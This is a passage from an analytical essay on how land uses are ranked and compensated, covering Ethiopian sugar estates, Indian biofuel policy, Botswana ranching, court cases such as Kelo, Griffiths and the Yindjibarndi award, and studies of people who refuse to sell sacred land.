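In the last two rows of the table, the plantations are far ahead. Behnke and Kerven set these figures aside because they wanted to compare raw products with raw products, and much of the profit from sugar comes from the refinery. Their choice is fair if the question is what the land itself contributes. But a finance minister could reply that the refinery is there only because cane grows around it, and that herding would never have paid for one. In 2008–09, the Metahara estate earned less than herding if we leave out the refinery, and more than four times as much if we count it.

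Even the return per hectare depends on which land is counted. Behnke and Kerven divide the return from cane by the area under cane, but divide the return from sugar by the area of the whole estate, which is about twice as large. Using the area under cane for both would raise the figure for sugar to about 97,000 birr per hectare.

Another standard is how much money reaches the government. In 2007–08 it took 65 per cent of Metahara's sales, about $58 million, through taxes, dividends and special funds. Herders pay much less, partly because many sell animals across the border untaxed. Behnke and Kerven draw on the political scientist James C. Scott's argument that early Asian states cared less about the size of the economy than about the part they could collect. By that standard a sugar estate is the better use of the floodplain, even if it leaves Ethiopians as a whole no richer.

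They also considered stability of income. Metahara's income from sugar and molasses varied nearly six times as much from year to year as its income from cane would have at international prices. But at the prices a nearby state refinery paid its growers, income from cane was almost as unstable as income from sugar. They suggest measuring returns per cubic metre of water as well, since water in the Awash is becoming scarce. This would probably favour grazing, but they didn't calculate those returns.

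The clearest reversal they report is on the Senegal River, where irrigated farming earned more per hectare than the older mixture of uses it replaced, but less per unit of labour and capital. A family with plenty of land and few workers would do better with the old system, while a planner short of land would be right to prefer irrigation.

Ethiopia's leaders cared about more than income. In 2011 the prime minister, Meles Zenawi, defended a much larger sugar scheme on the Omo River, saying "We want our people to have a modern life". Comparing birr per hectare doesn't prove him wrong, because a modern life may be worth having even if it lowers farm income. But people can check whether a plantation would give a modern life to those it displaces. The government planned to give 2,050 resettled households three quarters of a hectare of irrigated land each, or about 1,540 hectares out of nearly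 400,000. Behnke and Kerven argue that if herding and flood farming on the Omo earn about as much as irrigated crops, fair compensation would require giving back all the irrigated land.

### Land that officials recorded as waste

When the Ethiopian state lost control of some of its cotton farms around 1990, a thorn tree called *Prosopis juliflora* spread across the fields, and anyone who wanted to farm there again had to clear it. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, people use the same species as fuel for cooking and for factories.

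India's national biofuel policy of 2009 allows biofuel crops only on "wastelands", the official term for marginal land. The policy doesn't explain how to identify a wasteland, although an earlier government document had counted at least 17.4 million hectares as available. The favoured crop was *Jatropha curcas*, a shrub whose oily seeds can be made into biodiesel. In *Wasteland energy-scapes*, Baka and Bailis (2014) asked what people would lose if Jatropha replaced Prosopis in Sattur, a subdistrict of Tamil Nadu where Prosopis covers more than a third of the land.

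The study surveyed 158 users and producers of Prosopis, including households, restaurants, brick makers, paper mills and a power station, as well as two Jatropha companies. It estimated the useful energy from each species, meaning the energy left after losses in the stove, boiler or engine. Prosopis was supplying about 825 terajoules of useful energy a year. Jatropha on the same area would supply about 80 terajoules as biodiesel, or 335 if people also burned all the by-products and the uprooted Prosopis. Prosopis therefore supplied 2.5 to 10.3 times as much.

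Measuring useful energy helped Jatropha in the comparison, because a cooking stove in Sattur captures about 12 per cent of the energy in the wood, whereas a diesel engine uses about 28 per cent of the energy in its fuel. If Baka and Bailis had compared the energy in the harvested plants, Prosopis would have provided about fourteen times as much energy as Jatropha, excluding Jatropha's by-products.

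The period matters even more. People in Sattur were cutting about 222,000 tonnes of Prosopis a year, but only about 91,000 tonnes were growing back. If they cut no more than that, and the useful energy fell in proportion, Prosopis would supply about 340 terajoules. This is still four times as much as Jatropha biodiesel alone, but almost the same as the biodiesel and by-products together. With the highest seed yields Baka and Bailis tested, Jatropha and its by-products would supply 500 terajoules, well ahead of Prosopis. But such yields were unlikely, since Jatropha had yielded less than its promoters expected, and by the time of the survey production had stalled across India.

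According to the Indian research institute TERI, the government promoted biofuels mainly to reduce dependence on imported crude oil. Measured by the amount of diesel replaced rather than by terajoules, Jatropha is better than Prosopis, however much heat Prosopis gives, because biodiesel can run a lorry and firewood can't. The ranking changes with the standard, and a defender of the policy could fairly complain that Baka and Bailis had compared different kinds of energy.

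Baka and Bailis make the same point themselves, and add reasons to think that Jatropha might fail by the government's standard too. Growing and processing it would use about 242 terajoules of energy a year, including fertiliser, irrigation and transport, to produce about 295 terajoules before engine losses. Households that lost their firewood might also switch to bottled gas, which could increase India's fuel imports. Baka and Bailis don't calculate the overall effect on imports, so it remains uncertain whether the policy would have failed by the government's standard.

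The answer also depends on whose energy we count. About four fifths of the useful energy from Prosopis stays in Sattur. All the Jatropha biodiesel would first go to a depot 230 kilometres away for testing and blending, and at most 61 terajoules from by-products and uprooted trees would be used locally. Prosopis also provides about seven times as many jobs per hectare as Jatropha, at higher wages. But Prosopis isn't better by every standard. It is an invasive species, and wood smoke in the home, which Baka and Bailis left out of their comparison, is a major cause of disease.

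The official description of the land included none of these uses. Baka (2014), in *What wastelands*, points out that the government had spread Prosopis across India under an earlier wasteland development programme. Officials were thus proposing to improve land that an earlier improvement had already changed, and that they still called waste. On a land-use map, land whose use nobody recorded looks the same as unused land. Locke made a similar mistake when he used English prices.

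Correcting that mistake doesn't require a new standard, because anyone who wants India to have more energy has a reason to find out how much energy a piece of land already supplies. The results for Sattur may not hold everywhere. Scrubland, the category that includes Prosopis, covers 18.5 million hectares of India, and Baka and Bailis call for more research on how much people elsewhere rely on it for fuel.

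### Output per animal and output per hectare

Two people can measure the same product and get opposite rankings because they divide it by different things. In the 1960s and 1970s, development agencies tried to raise livestock production in Africa by replacing communal grazing with fenced ranches. In Botswana, the ranches looked far better when measured per cow. Over four years, each ranch cow produced the equivalent of 188 kilograms of 18-month-old calf a year, compared with 86 kilograms for each cow on communal land. More ranch cows gave birth each year, and their calves grew faster.

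de Ridder and Wagenaar (1986), in *Energy and protein balances in traditional livestock systems and ranching*, confirmed that ranches in eastern Botswana produced more per animal, but found that traditional herding produced more per hectare. This was true whether they measured energy or protein. Traditional herders keep more animals on the same land, so each animal gets less grass but the land as a whole produces more food. With the calf weights above, communal land would produce more calf per hectare than a ranch if it carried at least 2.2 times as many cows, even before counting any milk.

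Both findings can be correct, but they aren't equally useful for every purpose. If a country wants as much food as possible from a limited area of pasture, it should look at output per hectare. Output per animal matters more to an owner who has to buy each cow or pay someone to look after it. Anyone who promised that ranches would produce more food from the same land was wrong by their own standard, because they had relied on output per animal. An agency that wanted heavier cattle for export did not make this mistake.

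The higher output per hectare might not last. De Ridder and Wagenaar warned that heavier stocking could increase the risk of degrading the pasture and make feed shortages more frequent. They still expected that reducing the herds would lower national food production and employment.

The comparison changes again when the standard is economic return. *Livestock production economics on communal land in Botswana* (2008) found that small-scale herding gave households an important income, but only because of subsidies, and added very little to the national economy. Fenced ranches in the more remote communal areas didn't pay for either their owners or the country. Larger unfenced herds were economically worthwhile for the country, though they earned little per hectare. So the evidence that traditional herding produces more food per hectare doesn't show that it is the better use economically, and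 the economic case for ranching is no stronger.

### Crops grown and people fed

Farmers usually measure yields in tonnes per hectare, but a tonne of sugar cane is mostly water, while a tonne of soybeans is rich in protein. The share of Brazil's harvest that goes to fuel and other non-food uses therefore depends on the unit. Around the year 2000, it was 27 per cent by weight, 14 per cent by calories and only 5 per cent by protein.

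A larger change comes from counting only the calories that reach people as food. At 2,700 calories per person per day, an average hectare of American cropland in about 2000 grew enough to feed 16.1 people, and an average Indian hectare enough for 6.5. But American farmers grew much of their crop for animals. Grain-fed beef cattle turn about 3 per cent of the calories in their feed into meat, and dairy cows turn about 40 per cent into milk. After these losses and other non-food uses, the American hectare fed 5.4 people and the Indian hectare 5.9.

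Among four large producers, the United States ranked first by calories grown, followed by China, Brazil and India. By people fed, China ranked first with 8.4 per hectare, followed by India, the United States and Brazil. The American harvest figure was correct, so India's move above the United States comes from the change of standard. By Vattel's standard of how many people the land supports, American cropland was put to slightly worse use than Indian cropland, although it grew far more calories.

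The gap between crops grown and food available has since widened. Project Drawdown's *Only half of calories produced on croplands are available for human consumption* describes a later study of the 50 crops that supply nearly all the calories grown on cropland. Total production rose by about 24 per cent between 2010 and 2020, but calories for people to eat rose by only 17 per cent. In 2020 about 84 per cent of India's crop calories fed people, compared with about 23 per cent in the United States. Project Drawdown's *We could feed 14.5 billion with today's cropland. Why aren't we?* explains that 40 per cent of crop calories worldwide went to livestock, and only 5 per cent came back as meat, milk and eggs.

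Researchers call the missing calories "lost", which is accurate if the purpose of cropland is to supply calories. Someone who enjoys beef wouldn't say the maize had been wasted, any more than a wine drinker thinks grapes are wasted on wine. But these figures weaken a common argument for intensive farming. A company that wants land because "the world needs food" has chosen feeding people as its standard, and if it then grows maize for beef cattle, it should expect others to judge it by how many people the land feeds.

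"People fed" is calories divided by an average diet, and it doesn't measure whether any hungry person received them. The figures for 2000 also leave out meat from grass-fed animals, so they can't be used to compare cropland with Afar pasture. Even by the standard of calories, grazing may well be the best use of land too dry for crops, because people can't eat grass.

### Meanings that studies rarely measure

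All of these studies measure money, energy, food or jobs, but not what the Awash floodplain means to the Afar, or whether a family in Sattur would mind losing a place it has always known. The omission is common. A 2022 assessment by the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which advises governments on the state of nature, reviewed more than a thousand valuation studies. Of these, 74 per cent dealt with instrumental values, which treat nature as a means to something else, such as food or income. Another 20 per cent dealt with the value of nature for its own sake, and only 6 per cent with what IPBES calls relational values, such as belonging to a place or having a duty to care for it.

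These percentages show what researchers have chosen to study, not how much each value matters. A survey that leaves out graves can't be evidence that graves matter less than maize, or that they matter more.

People can't choose the standard by measuring either, but once they agree on what they want, measurements can help them choose a metric. Behnke and Kerven had good reason to count income per hectare, because floodplain was scarce and dry plains were not. When water became scarce too, they had equally good reason to suggest counting income per cubic metre of water. Both reasons depend on income being what matters. A herder who would accept a lower income to keep moving with his animals can agree with every figure in their table and still reject the ranking.

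The people on the land seldom get to choose the standard. Only 1 per cent of the studies that IPBES reviewed involved the people concerned at every stage, from deciding what to value to interpreting the results.

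## How courts and appraisers value competing uses

A researcher can report that one use of a floodplain earns more and another feeds more people, and leave the ranking to the reader. A court has to order someone to pay or to leave, so it needs a standard, or several standards and some way to combine them. Judges also explain their orders in writing, so it is fairly easy to see what they considered.

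### "Highest and best use"

Appraisers value land at its "highest and best use". This use must be legally permissible, physically possible and financially feasible. It must also be maximally productive, which means that it gives the land a higher market value than any other use that meets those conditions.

Suppose an appraiser is valuing a hectare at the edge of a town. A warehouse would bring the highest price, but zoning forbids one. The ground is too soft for a block of flats. A congregation would like to build a chapel there but can't raise the money. That leaves vegetables and houses. A farmer would pay $60,000 for the land. Houses would sell for $3.6 million and cost $3 million to build, including the builder's profit, so a builder could pay up to $600,000. Housing is the highest and best use, and the appraiser will value the land at about $600,000 even if the owner grows vegetables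 on it and has no plans to stop.

An appraiser who correctly finds that houses are the most valuable use of a site has learned what buyers will pay. Her finding doesn't show that houses would be better for the town than vegetables or a chapel. She ruled out the chapel because the people who wanted it had too little money, and food or beauty can affect her result only if some buyer will pay for it.

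The law adds other standards. When legislators protect graves or wetlands, they rule out some uses before the appraiser compares the rest. If the council rezoned the hectare to allow the warehouse, its "best" use would change, even though the soil and the town's needs stayed the same.

The highest-and-best-use test is only a rule for setting a price, but it often helps people who are losing their land. If the government takes a vegetable farm for a road, the owner can claim the price of building land rather than farmland.

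### Kelo v. City of New London

The best-known American case about taking land for a more productive use came from New London, a Connecticut city with an unemployment rate nearly twice the state's. In 2000 the city approved a plan to replace much of the Fort Trumbull neighbourhood with a hotel, offices, shops and new homes, next to a research centre that the drug company Pfizer was building. The city expected more than a thousand jobs and higher tax revenue. Most owners sold, but nine refused. They included Susette Kelo, after whom the case is named, and Wilhelmina Dery, who had lived in her house since her birth in 1918. Nobody claimed their houses were in bad condition.

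The US Constitution lets governments take private property for "public use" if they pay just compensation. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the city. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that "public use" covers any public purpose, that economic development is one, and that the city had a carefully considered plan for it. He left the city to judge whether a hotel was a better use of the land than Dery's house, and he declined to require reasonable certainty that the expected jobs would arrive.

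Jobs and tax revenue are also different standards from the appraiser's. Expensive holiday homes might give the land its highest price but create almost no jobs.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected in her dissent that almost any property could be put to a more productive use. A large business usually brings in more tax than a family home, so if more jobs and revenue are enough to justify a taking, a city may replace any home with a shopping mall or "any farm with a factory". She would have allowed such a taking only where the existing use was harming the public, as slum housing had in an earlier case. Stevens answered that a city would arouse suspicion if it transferred one person's property to another outside any overall plan, and that courts could deal with such a case when it arose.

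A plan makes it harder for a city to do a favour for one buyer, but it doesn't answer O'Connor's objection, because a city can write a plan around whichever business will pay the most tax. She objected to the taking, though, and her objection doesn't show that jobs are a bad standard.

American courts normally measure just compensation by market value, so Dery's eighty-odd years in the house added nothing to what the city owed for it. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in his dissent that "no compensation is possible for the subjective value of these lands" to the people displaced.

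The developer couldn't find financing for the project, and Pfizer announced in 2009 that it was leaving New London. The cleared land lay empty for well over a decade, producing neither jobs nor taxes, until the city turned to plans for housing and a recreation centre. Like Ethiopia's state cotton farms, the project failed by the standard its promoters had chosen, which is a reason to distrust forecasts, especially those that nobody has to prove.

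### Half the price of freehold

Australian courts award compensation for attachment to land, and they assess it separately from the land's price. The leading case is the High Court of Australia's *Northern Territory v Mr A. Griffiths (deceased) and Lorraine Jones* (2019), usually called *Griffiths*. It concerned Timber Creek, a town of about 230 people. Between 1980 and 1996, the Northern Territory government granted land and built public works there on about 127 hectares where the Ngaliwurru and Nungali peoples held native title. Native title is the Australian term for rights in land that Indigenous people hold under their own laws and customs.

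These peoples had rights to hunt, gather food, camp, hold ceremonies and protect sacred sites. But their title was "non-exclusive" because of grazing leases dating back to 1882. They had no right to keep other people out or to use the land commercially.

To find the economic loss, the judges started from the price of freehold, the fullest form of ordinary ownership. They held that exclusive native title is generally worth as much as freehold, even though nobody can sell it, and then made a deduction because these rights were more limited. Two lower courts had used the same method and deducted less. All sums in the Australian cases are in Australian dollars.

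| | Trial judge, 2016 | Full Federal Court, 2017 | High Court, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of freehold value | 80% | 65% | 50% |
| Economic loss | $512,400 | $416,325 | $320,250 |
| Interest | $1,488,261 | $1,183,121 | $910,100 |
| Cultural loss | $1,300,000 | $1,300,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Total | $3,300,661 | $2,899,446 | $2,530,350 |

The claimants had asked for the full freehold value, arguing that anything less was racially discriminatory. The High Court answered that a right to exclude others is worth more than a right to share, whoever holds it. It thought these rights were worth at most half the freehold value, and it settled on half because no party had argued for less.

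The court found the economic value of the claimants' rights by imagining a sale between a willing but not anxious buyer and seller. It admitted "a degree of artificiality" in this, because the claimants would not have wanted to sell and nobody could lawfully have bought the rights. It still thought the rights had a price, which was what the claimants could fairly have demanded for giving them up.

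Wayne Lonergan, an expert for the Northern Territory, had started instead from the price of a large rural block nearby that had no road, power or water, on the theory that people who hunt and hold ceremonies gain nothing from such services. He then added half the difference between that price and the market value of the town land. The court replied that he had valued some other land on which the claimants might have lived in the same way. The law required the value of their rights in this land, and under *Griffiths*' version of highest and best use, that value includes the land's possible future uses as well as what its holders had done with it.

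Interest came to nearly three times the economic loss because decades had passed. The claimants wanted compound interest, which would have been much more. The court allowed only simple interest, since there was little evidence that they would have invested the money at a profit. It also refused to count whatever the government had gained from the land, holding that compensation depends on what the claimants lost.

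### What the community would think fair

The cultural award was about twice the land's freehold value of $640,500, a figure inferred from the three sums for economic loss. It compensated the claimants for losing their connection to the land and the spiritual sustenance they drew from it. For example, the trial judge had heard that the government built water tanks on the path of the dingo Dreaming, one of the ancestral journeys that, in Aboriginal belief, formed the country.

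The High Court had a good reason not to derive the sum for cultural loss from the price of land. Land in a developed area fetches more because a buyer can do more with it, but development may already have weakened people's connection to that land before the government takes it. People may feel the loss of remote land with little market value far more keenly. Cultural loss can therefore be greater where the price is lower, so it can't be calculated as a fixed percentage of the price. A buyer also wouldn't pay for the connection, since he wouldn't acquire it.

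The court had no price to work from, so it called for a "social judgment" of what the Australian community would now regard as appropriate, fair or just. This replaces a market standard with a standard of fairness between the people who lost the land and the society that took it. An award can still be wrong under this standard. The court wrote of what society would "rightly regard" as appropriate, so a judge couldn't set the award by opinion poll, and a higher court can overturn an award that is far too large or too small.

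A judge who awards what the community would think fair still has no method for putting a dollar figure on damage to a Dreaming track. Most people in that community don't share the claimants' beliefs about the land, and only the claimants fully understand the loss. But a judge could hardly let the claimants set the figure alone, since they are asking for the money.

### The Yindjibarndi and the Fortescue mines

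The Yindjibarndi people of Western Australia have since tested these principles on a much larger scale. In 2003 they claimed native title over part of the Pilbara, a region rich in iron ore. While they waited for a decision, the state granted mining rights there to Fortescue, which opened the first of four large pits in 2012 without their agreement. In 2017 the courts recognised their title, which is exclusive over some of the land.

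In the Federal Court of Australia's *Yindjibarndi Ngurra Aboriginal Corporation RNTBC v State of Western Australia (No 2)* (2026), Justice Stephen Burley had to compensate them for mining rights covering 563 square kilometres, of which the mines occupy about 135. He gave his reasons in May and made final orders on 1 July. According to the Federal Court of Australia's summary and Mondaq's *Yindjibarndi And WA Government To Appeal $150 Million Federal Court Native Title*, the two sides and the judge arrived at these figures:

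| | Economic loss | Cultural loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yindjibarndi claim | More than $800 million | $1 billion |
| Western Australia's figure | $128,114 | $5 million to $10 million |
| Fortescue's figure | No more than $95,197 | No more than $8 million |
| Court's award | $136,757, plus $217,152 interest | $150 million |

The Yindjibarndi's claim for economic loss was more than eight thousand times as large as Fortescue's figure, mainly because the two sides used different standards. The Yindjibarndi argued that mining companies in the Pilbara typically pay traditional owners a royalty of about 0.5 per cent, and they wanted the equivalent until the mines close, which they expected in 2045. The state and Fortescue relied on the freehold price, treating the land as largely suited to grazing. Burley broadly accepted the freehold method. He held that *Griffiths* and the Native Title Act ruled out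 the royalty measure, and that the evidence hadn't proved the sum claimed in any case.

Native title on this land includes no right to the minerals. Iron mining, the most lucrative use, therefore belonged to somebody else and was not the native title holders' highest and best use. Mining Technology puts Fortescue's revenue from the area since 2013 at around $80 billion. At that average rate, the mines take in the equivalent of the award for economic loss, before interest, in about twelve minutes. Revenue isn't profit, and the ore would have been worth little without the railway and the machines. Still, a grazing price is a strange guide to what the owners could have obtained for their consent if the law had required it.

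Burley assessed economic loss for each mining right separately. He assessed cultural loss across Yindjibarndi country as a whole, because his witnesses saw it that way. They described the land as sentient and home to the spirits of their ancestors. The mines had completely destroyed 124 recorded heritage sites and cut through songlines, the routes of ancestral beings remembered in song. Burley compared the harm to losing a limb, which weakens the whole body. He made very little allowance for the land's eventual return to the Yindjibarndi, since they may not be able to enter the mined area until about 2100 and some of the harm is permanent. He made a significant allowance outside the mines, where the damage was much lighter.

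He also compared the case with two earlier awards. Multiplying the rate per square kilometre in *Griffiths* by the whole area gave about $576 million, which he rejected as excessive, and multiplying it by the area of the mines alone gave about $139 million. The second award, for a mine at McArthur River in the Northern Territory, was $60 million before a deduction for benefits under an agreement with the mine's owner. Burley used these rates only as a rough check, and it is easy to see why:

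| Case | Area counted | Cultural loss | Per square kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Griffiths* | 1.27 km² | $1.3 million | $1.02 million |
| McArthur River | 130.7 km² | $60 million | $0.46 million |
| Yindjibarndi, all the land claimed for | 563 km² | $150 million | $0.27 million |
| Yindjibarndi, the mines only | 135.48 km² | $150 million | $1.11 million |

The Yindjibarndi award is the lowest of the three per square kilometre if we count all the land and the highest if we count only the mines. Burley describes everything he took into account but gives no calculation that leads to the sum of $150 million.

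All three parties have appealed. Torre (2026) reports in *Yindjibarndi Ngurra Aboriginal Corporation lodges Full Court appeal in native title compensation* that the Yindjibarndi voted unanimously to challenge both amounts and the rejection of the royalty measure. McNamara (2026) reported in May that their chief executive, Michael Woodley, had called the $150 million "the amount the broader Australian community would regard as appropriate". His statement accurately describes the legal test but does not say that the amount is enough.

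The State of Western Australia's *Notice of Appeal* (2026) calls the cultural award "manifestly excessive". The state complains that Burley gave inadequate reasons for a sum 115 times the one in *Griffiths*, and that he shouldn't have used a rate per hectare even for comparison. Its first argument is that the claim fell under the state's Mining Act, and if that succeeds, it wants the court to dismiss the whole application. Yet its attorney-general, Tony Buti, said that the state supports compensation from Fortescue and wants clear law for future negotiations, according to Xinhua's *West Australian gov't to appeal Aboriginal compensation ruling against mining giant Fortescue* (2026). Fortescue also appealed in September, McNamara reported in *Fortescue third to appeal against Federal Court's native title compensation ruling* (2026). The notices that the Yindjibarndi and the state filed in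 August give no hearing date, and the $150 million may not be final.

### Paying for a loss and measuring it

Burley did not find that the Yindjibarndi would be as well off culturally with the mines and $150 million as they would have been with neither, which would have to be true if the money measured their cultural loss. He wrote that to them the loss of the land is like the death of a child. Courts sometimes order payments to bereaved parents too, and nobody takes the payment to show what the child was worth to them.

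A compensation award sets what one party should pay another, which can depend on things unrelated to the size of the loss, such as what earlier claimants received or how the lawyers argued. *Griffiths* put economic loss at half the freehold value partly because nobody proposed less, a reason that wouldn't justify a measurement. The High Court did require "economic equivalence" between the payment and what the claimants had lost, but only for the economic part, where there is at least a hypothetical price to match. More generally, it said compensation should restore people to their former position "so far as money can do".

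Courts speak of "assessing" cultural loss, compare cases, and award more for greater harm. Someone could object that this is a rough form of measurement, and that is partly right. Burley evidently thought that the Yindjibarndi had lost more than the people of Timber Creek, and his award reflects that ranking. But he could rank the two losses without supposing that one was 115 times the other. In the terms used earlier, the losses are comparable, but the awards don't show that they are commensurable with each other or with money.

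The $150 million award is a judgement about what Fortescue fairly owes the Yindjibarndi, and Burley didn't have to decide whether the mines should exist in order to make it. Subtracting the award from the mines' profits would leave billions, but that shows only that Fortescue can afford to pay. To argue that mining was the better use even after allowing for the harm to the Yindjibarndi, an economist would have to subtract a measure of their loss.

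Awards can become prices in practice, whatever judges intend. The next mining company can look up the rate per square kilometre and budget for it, and if the rate is low enough, the company may prefer paying it to reaching an agreement with the people on the land. This is a good argument for larger awards, or for giving those people a right to refuse. It also leads some people to think courts shouldn't put a figure on sacred land at all.

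A court that refuses to put a figure on a loss leaves the people who suffered it with nothing for it. If Burley had declared the cultural loss beyond price and awarded nothing for it, Fortescue would have owed $353,909, including interest, for four iron mines. He couldn't restore the caves, and the state had lawfully granted the mining rights. Locke treated what had no price in England as worth next to nothing, and a court that declined to name a sum out of respect would produce the same result for the people before it.

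This reply justifies making an award, and it works just as well if the amount doesn't match the value of anything anyone lost. A judge can order $150 million because that is fair and awarding nothing would be worse. The recipients can take the money without accepting it as the value of their country, or they can leave it unclaimed, as the Sioux have done with the Black Hills award.

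## Studies of people who refuse to trade land for money

The market standard assumes that land can be exchanged for money, and that a high enough offer will show what the land is worth to its holders. Most landowners do sell for enough money, but some people have refused very large sums, and researchers have tried to find out what these refusals mean.

### The Black Hills

In the Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868, the United States promised the Sioux tribes, including the Lakota, a reservation containing the Black Hills of South Dakota. After an expedition found gold there, the government sent commissioners in 1875, who offered to buy the Hills for $6 million or rent them for $400,000 a year. The tribal leaders knew about the minerals and refused to sell for less than $70 million, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980). The talks failed, and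 Congress took the land in 1877.

A century later, the Court of Claims put the market value of the Hills in 1877 at $17.1 million. It added simple interest of 5 per cent a year, which brought the total to about $105 million, the starting figure in PBS's *Why the Sioux are refusing $1.3 billion*. Compound interest would have brought it to about $2.6 billion. The Supreme Court upheld the award in 1980. Unlike the award in *Griffiths*, this one included nothing for the loss of a people's connection to the land.

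The tribes had still not accepted the money in May 2026, according to Colorado Politics' *Tribes sue to halt exploratory drilling in Black Hills* (2026). The Interior Department holds the money in trust and invests it. The Christian Science Monitor's *When $1 billion isn't enough* values the fund at $1.3 billion in 2011, and SDPB (2022), South Dakota's public broadcaster, put it at $2 billion. These figures are hard to check. When CNN asked the department for the balance in 2025, the Oglala Sioux objected, and their treasurer swore that the tribe had never made the balance public, according to Nauman, in *Black Hills still not for sale*. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Independent Auditors' Reports on the Tribal and Other Trust Funds* (2024) give only a combined total of $7.2 billion for all such funds. If SDPB was right, this award would be more than a quarter of that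 total.

Many of the people refusing this money are very poor. The Oglala reservation, Pine Ridge, is in one of the poorest counties in the country. But the tribes don't forfeit the award by refusing it, because it stays in trust and earns interest. Since refusing doesn't bring back the Hills, they are choosing between the money and their claim to the land. Mario Gonzalez, the lawyer who stopped the payment to the Oglala in 1980, told SDPB that accepting it could mean giving up all claims to the Black Hills. Even someone willing to sell the Hills at the right price would have a good reason to refuse on those terms.

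Madonna Thunder Hawk, a Lakota activist, gave The Christian Science Monitor a different reason for refusing the money. "What, you're going to buy and sell your mother?" she asked, adding that the Sioux would no longer be who they are if they took it. This resembles Raz's view that some goods exist only while people refuse to exchange them.

Some Sioux would take the money. Nineteen members of eight tribes sued in 2009 to have the Black Hills trust fund distributed, and a federal court dismissed their case two years later (Red Lodge, 2011, *Lawsuit over Black Hills trust fund dismissed*). The tribal governments still want the land, and in June 2026 all nine in South Dakota voted to develop legislation that would return federal land in the Black Hills (Perez, 2026, *Tribal Nations in South Dakota push forward Black Hills proposal*).

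Sioux tribes have also bought parts of Pe'Sla, a sacred meadow in the Black Hills where they hold ceremonies, in purchases made in 2012, 2015 and 2018, according to CBS News' *9 tribes sue to stop exploratory drilling in Black Hills*. So they object to selling sacred land, but not to every exchange of it for money.

### Orme Dam

The Yavapai of Arizona refused to sell before they had lost their land. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that builds dams in the western states, wanted to put Orme Dam where the Salt and Verde rivers meet. According to Cooper's *Waters Resist*, the plan dated from 1947 and the Yavapai resisted it for forty years. The dam would have brought water to a dry plain and flooded most of the small reservation where the Yavapai had lived since 1903. In 1976 they voted 144 to 57 against selling, although the sale would have paid them tens of millions of dollars.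 The government dropped the plan in 1981.

In *The Struggle for Water*, the sociologist Wendy Espeland studied the three groups closest to the dispute. The Bureau's older engineers were committed to the dam and couldn't understand why the Yavapai cared so little about its benefits. Its younger staff were committed to a method of listing the options, assessing each one's effects and comparing the results. The Yavapai held that their land was not a commodity.

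Espeland and another sociologist, Mitchell Stevens, use "commensuration" to mean comparing different things by a common metric. Commensuration is something people do, whereas commensurability is a relation between the things themselves. An analyst can score a flooded cemetery and a dry suburb from 0 to 10 whether or not both belong on any common scale.

A hypothetical example shows how this can change a decision. Suppose flood control has a weight of 0.5 and effects on the Yavapai have a weight of 0.1. The dam raises the flood score from 4 to 8, which adds 2 points to the total, and lowers the Yavapai score from 10 to 0, which subtracts 1 point. Building the dam therefore scores 1 point higher than not building it, even though the Yavapai get the lowest possible score. They could demand a larger weight so that their removal counts for more, but they would then be accepting that enough flood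 control makes up for it, when they had been asking whether the government could remove them at all.

The procedure also affected how the Yavapai had to present themselves. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required the Bureau to study the dam's effects. In *Legally Mediated Identity*, an article on the same dispute, Espeland argues that this requirement gave officials a forum for interpreting the community's interests. The meaning and limits of "Yavapai culture" became a subject of official study. People defending their home had to explain themselves as bearers of a culture that the dam would affect.

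Still, the younger staff's method helped to defeat the dam. McCool, a political scientist who reviewed Espeland's book, describes it as the story of how a small tribe and a group of "number-crunching bureaucrats" stopped the project. Even a table that misdescribes a loss can help to prevent it, because a systematic comparison has to include other ways of controlling floods and list harms that a dam's supporters would rather not discuss.

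McCool quotes Espeland on the distortions caused by trying "to commensurate the incommensurable". Espeland's study gives good evidence that the Yavapai rejected a common scale and that using one changed the question. It is weaker evidence that no such scale could exist, because people can also reject an accurate measure.

### Offering money for sacred land

Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran, Douglas Medin and Khalil Shikaki used experiments to test how people respond when an offer changes, which cases like these can't show. For *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), they surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. They began by asking settlers whether any benefit to their people could justify giving up part of the Land of Israel. They asked refugees the same question about the right to return to the homes their families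 had lost, and students about sovereignty over Jerusalem. Just under half of the settlers and about four fifths of the refugees said that no benefit could justify the concession. The researchers called such people moral absolutists.

Each person then read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. The first required only the concession. The second added a material benefit for the person's own side, such as money. The third instead required the other side to also give up something sacred to it. In the settlers' case, Israel would withdraw from nearly all of the West Bank and Gaza, and in the third version the Palestinians would also give up their right of return.

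Adding a benefit to the deal increased absolutists' opposition. If they were just holding out for a better offer, the benefit should have made the deal more acceptable, or at worst made no difference. Absolutists who read the deal with the added benefit showed more anger or disgust, and more readiness to support or expect violence, than those who read the basic deal. Absolutists were least hostile when the other side made a sacred concession of its own. People who weren't absolutists didn't react to the added benefit in this way.

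Each person was randomly assigned to see only one version, so the added benefit probably caused the extra anger. But the experiment measured anger and attitudes to violence, not the lowest sum anyone would accept. An economist could say that the money insulted the absolutists and that a much larger sum would have outweighed the insult. Because the researchers didn't keep raising the offer, the results can't rule this out, but they do show that the amount offered was counterproductive for these people.

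The response to the sacred concession matters as much as the response to money. People who had said that nothing could justify giving up the land still found one way of giving it up less bad than another. They could weigh their loss only against a loss of a similar kind.

### Absolute values that give way

In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found people more willing to trade. A protected value is one that a person says she wouldn't trade for any benefit. Baron and Leshner asked people who claimed to have such values about cases where the harm was small or unlikely and the benefit large. Many of them accepted the trade. Some also withdrew the absolute claim after trying to think of exceptions.

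If a value were strictly absolute, even a one-in-a-million chance of losing a single grave would outweigh any benefit. The people of the invented valley would have to stop lighting cooking fires near the hillside. Hardly anyone lives like this, so people who say they would never make a trade often mean they wouldn't make it in any case they had thought of.

Accepting a small risk is still different from agreeing to a sale. A mother who drives her daughter to school accepts a small chance of a fatal crash, but we wouldn't conclude that she would sell her daughter at some price. She might have a rule against selling children that doesn't forbid every risk to them. Baron and Leshner's participants were also answering questions about values in general, not deciding whether to leave their own land. Their results are a good reason to doubt that the values people call absolute really are, but they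 don't show what the Yavapai would have accepted.

### The gap between paying and accepting

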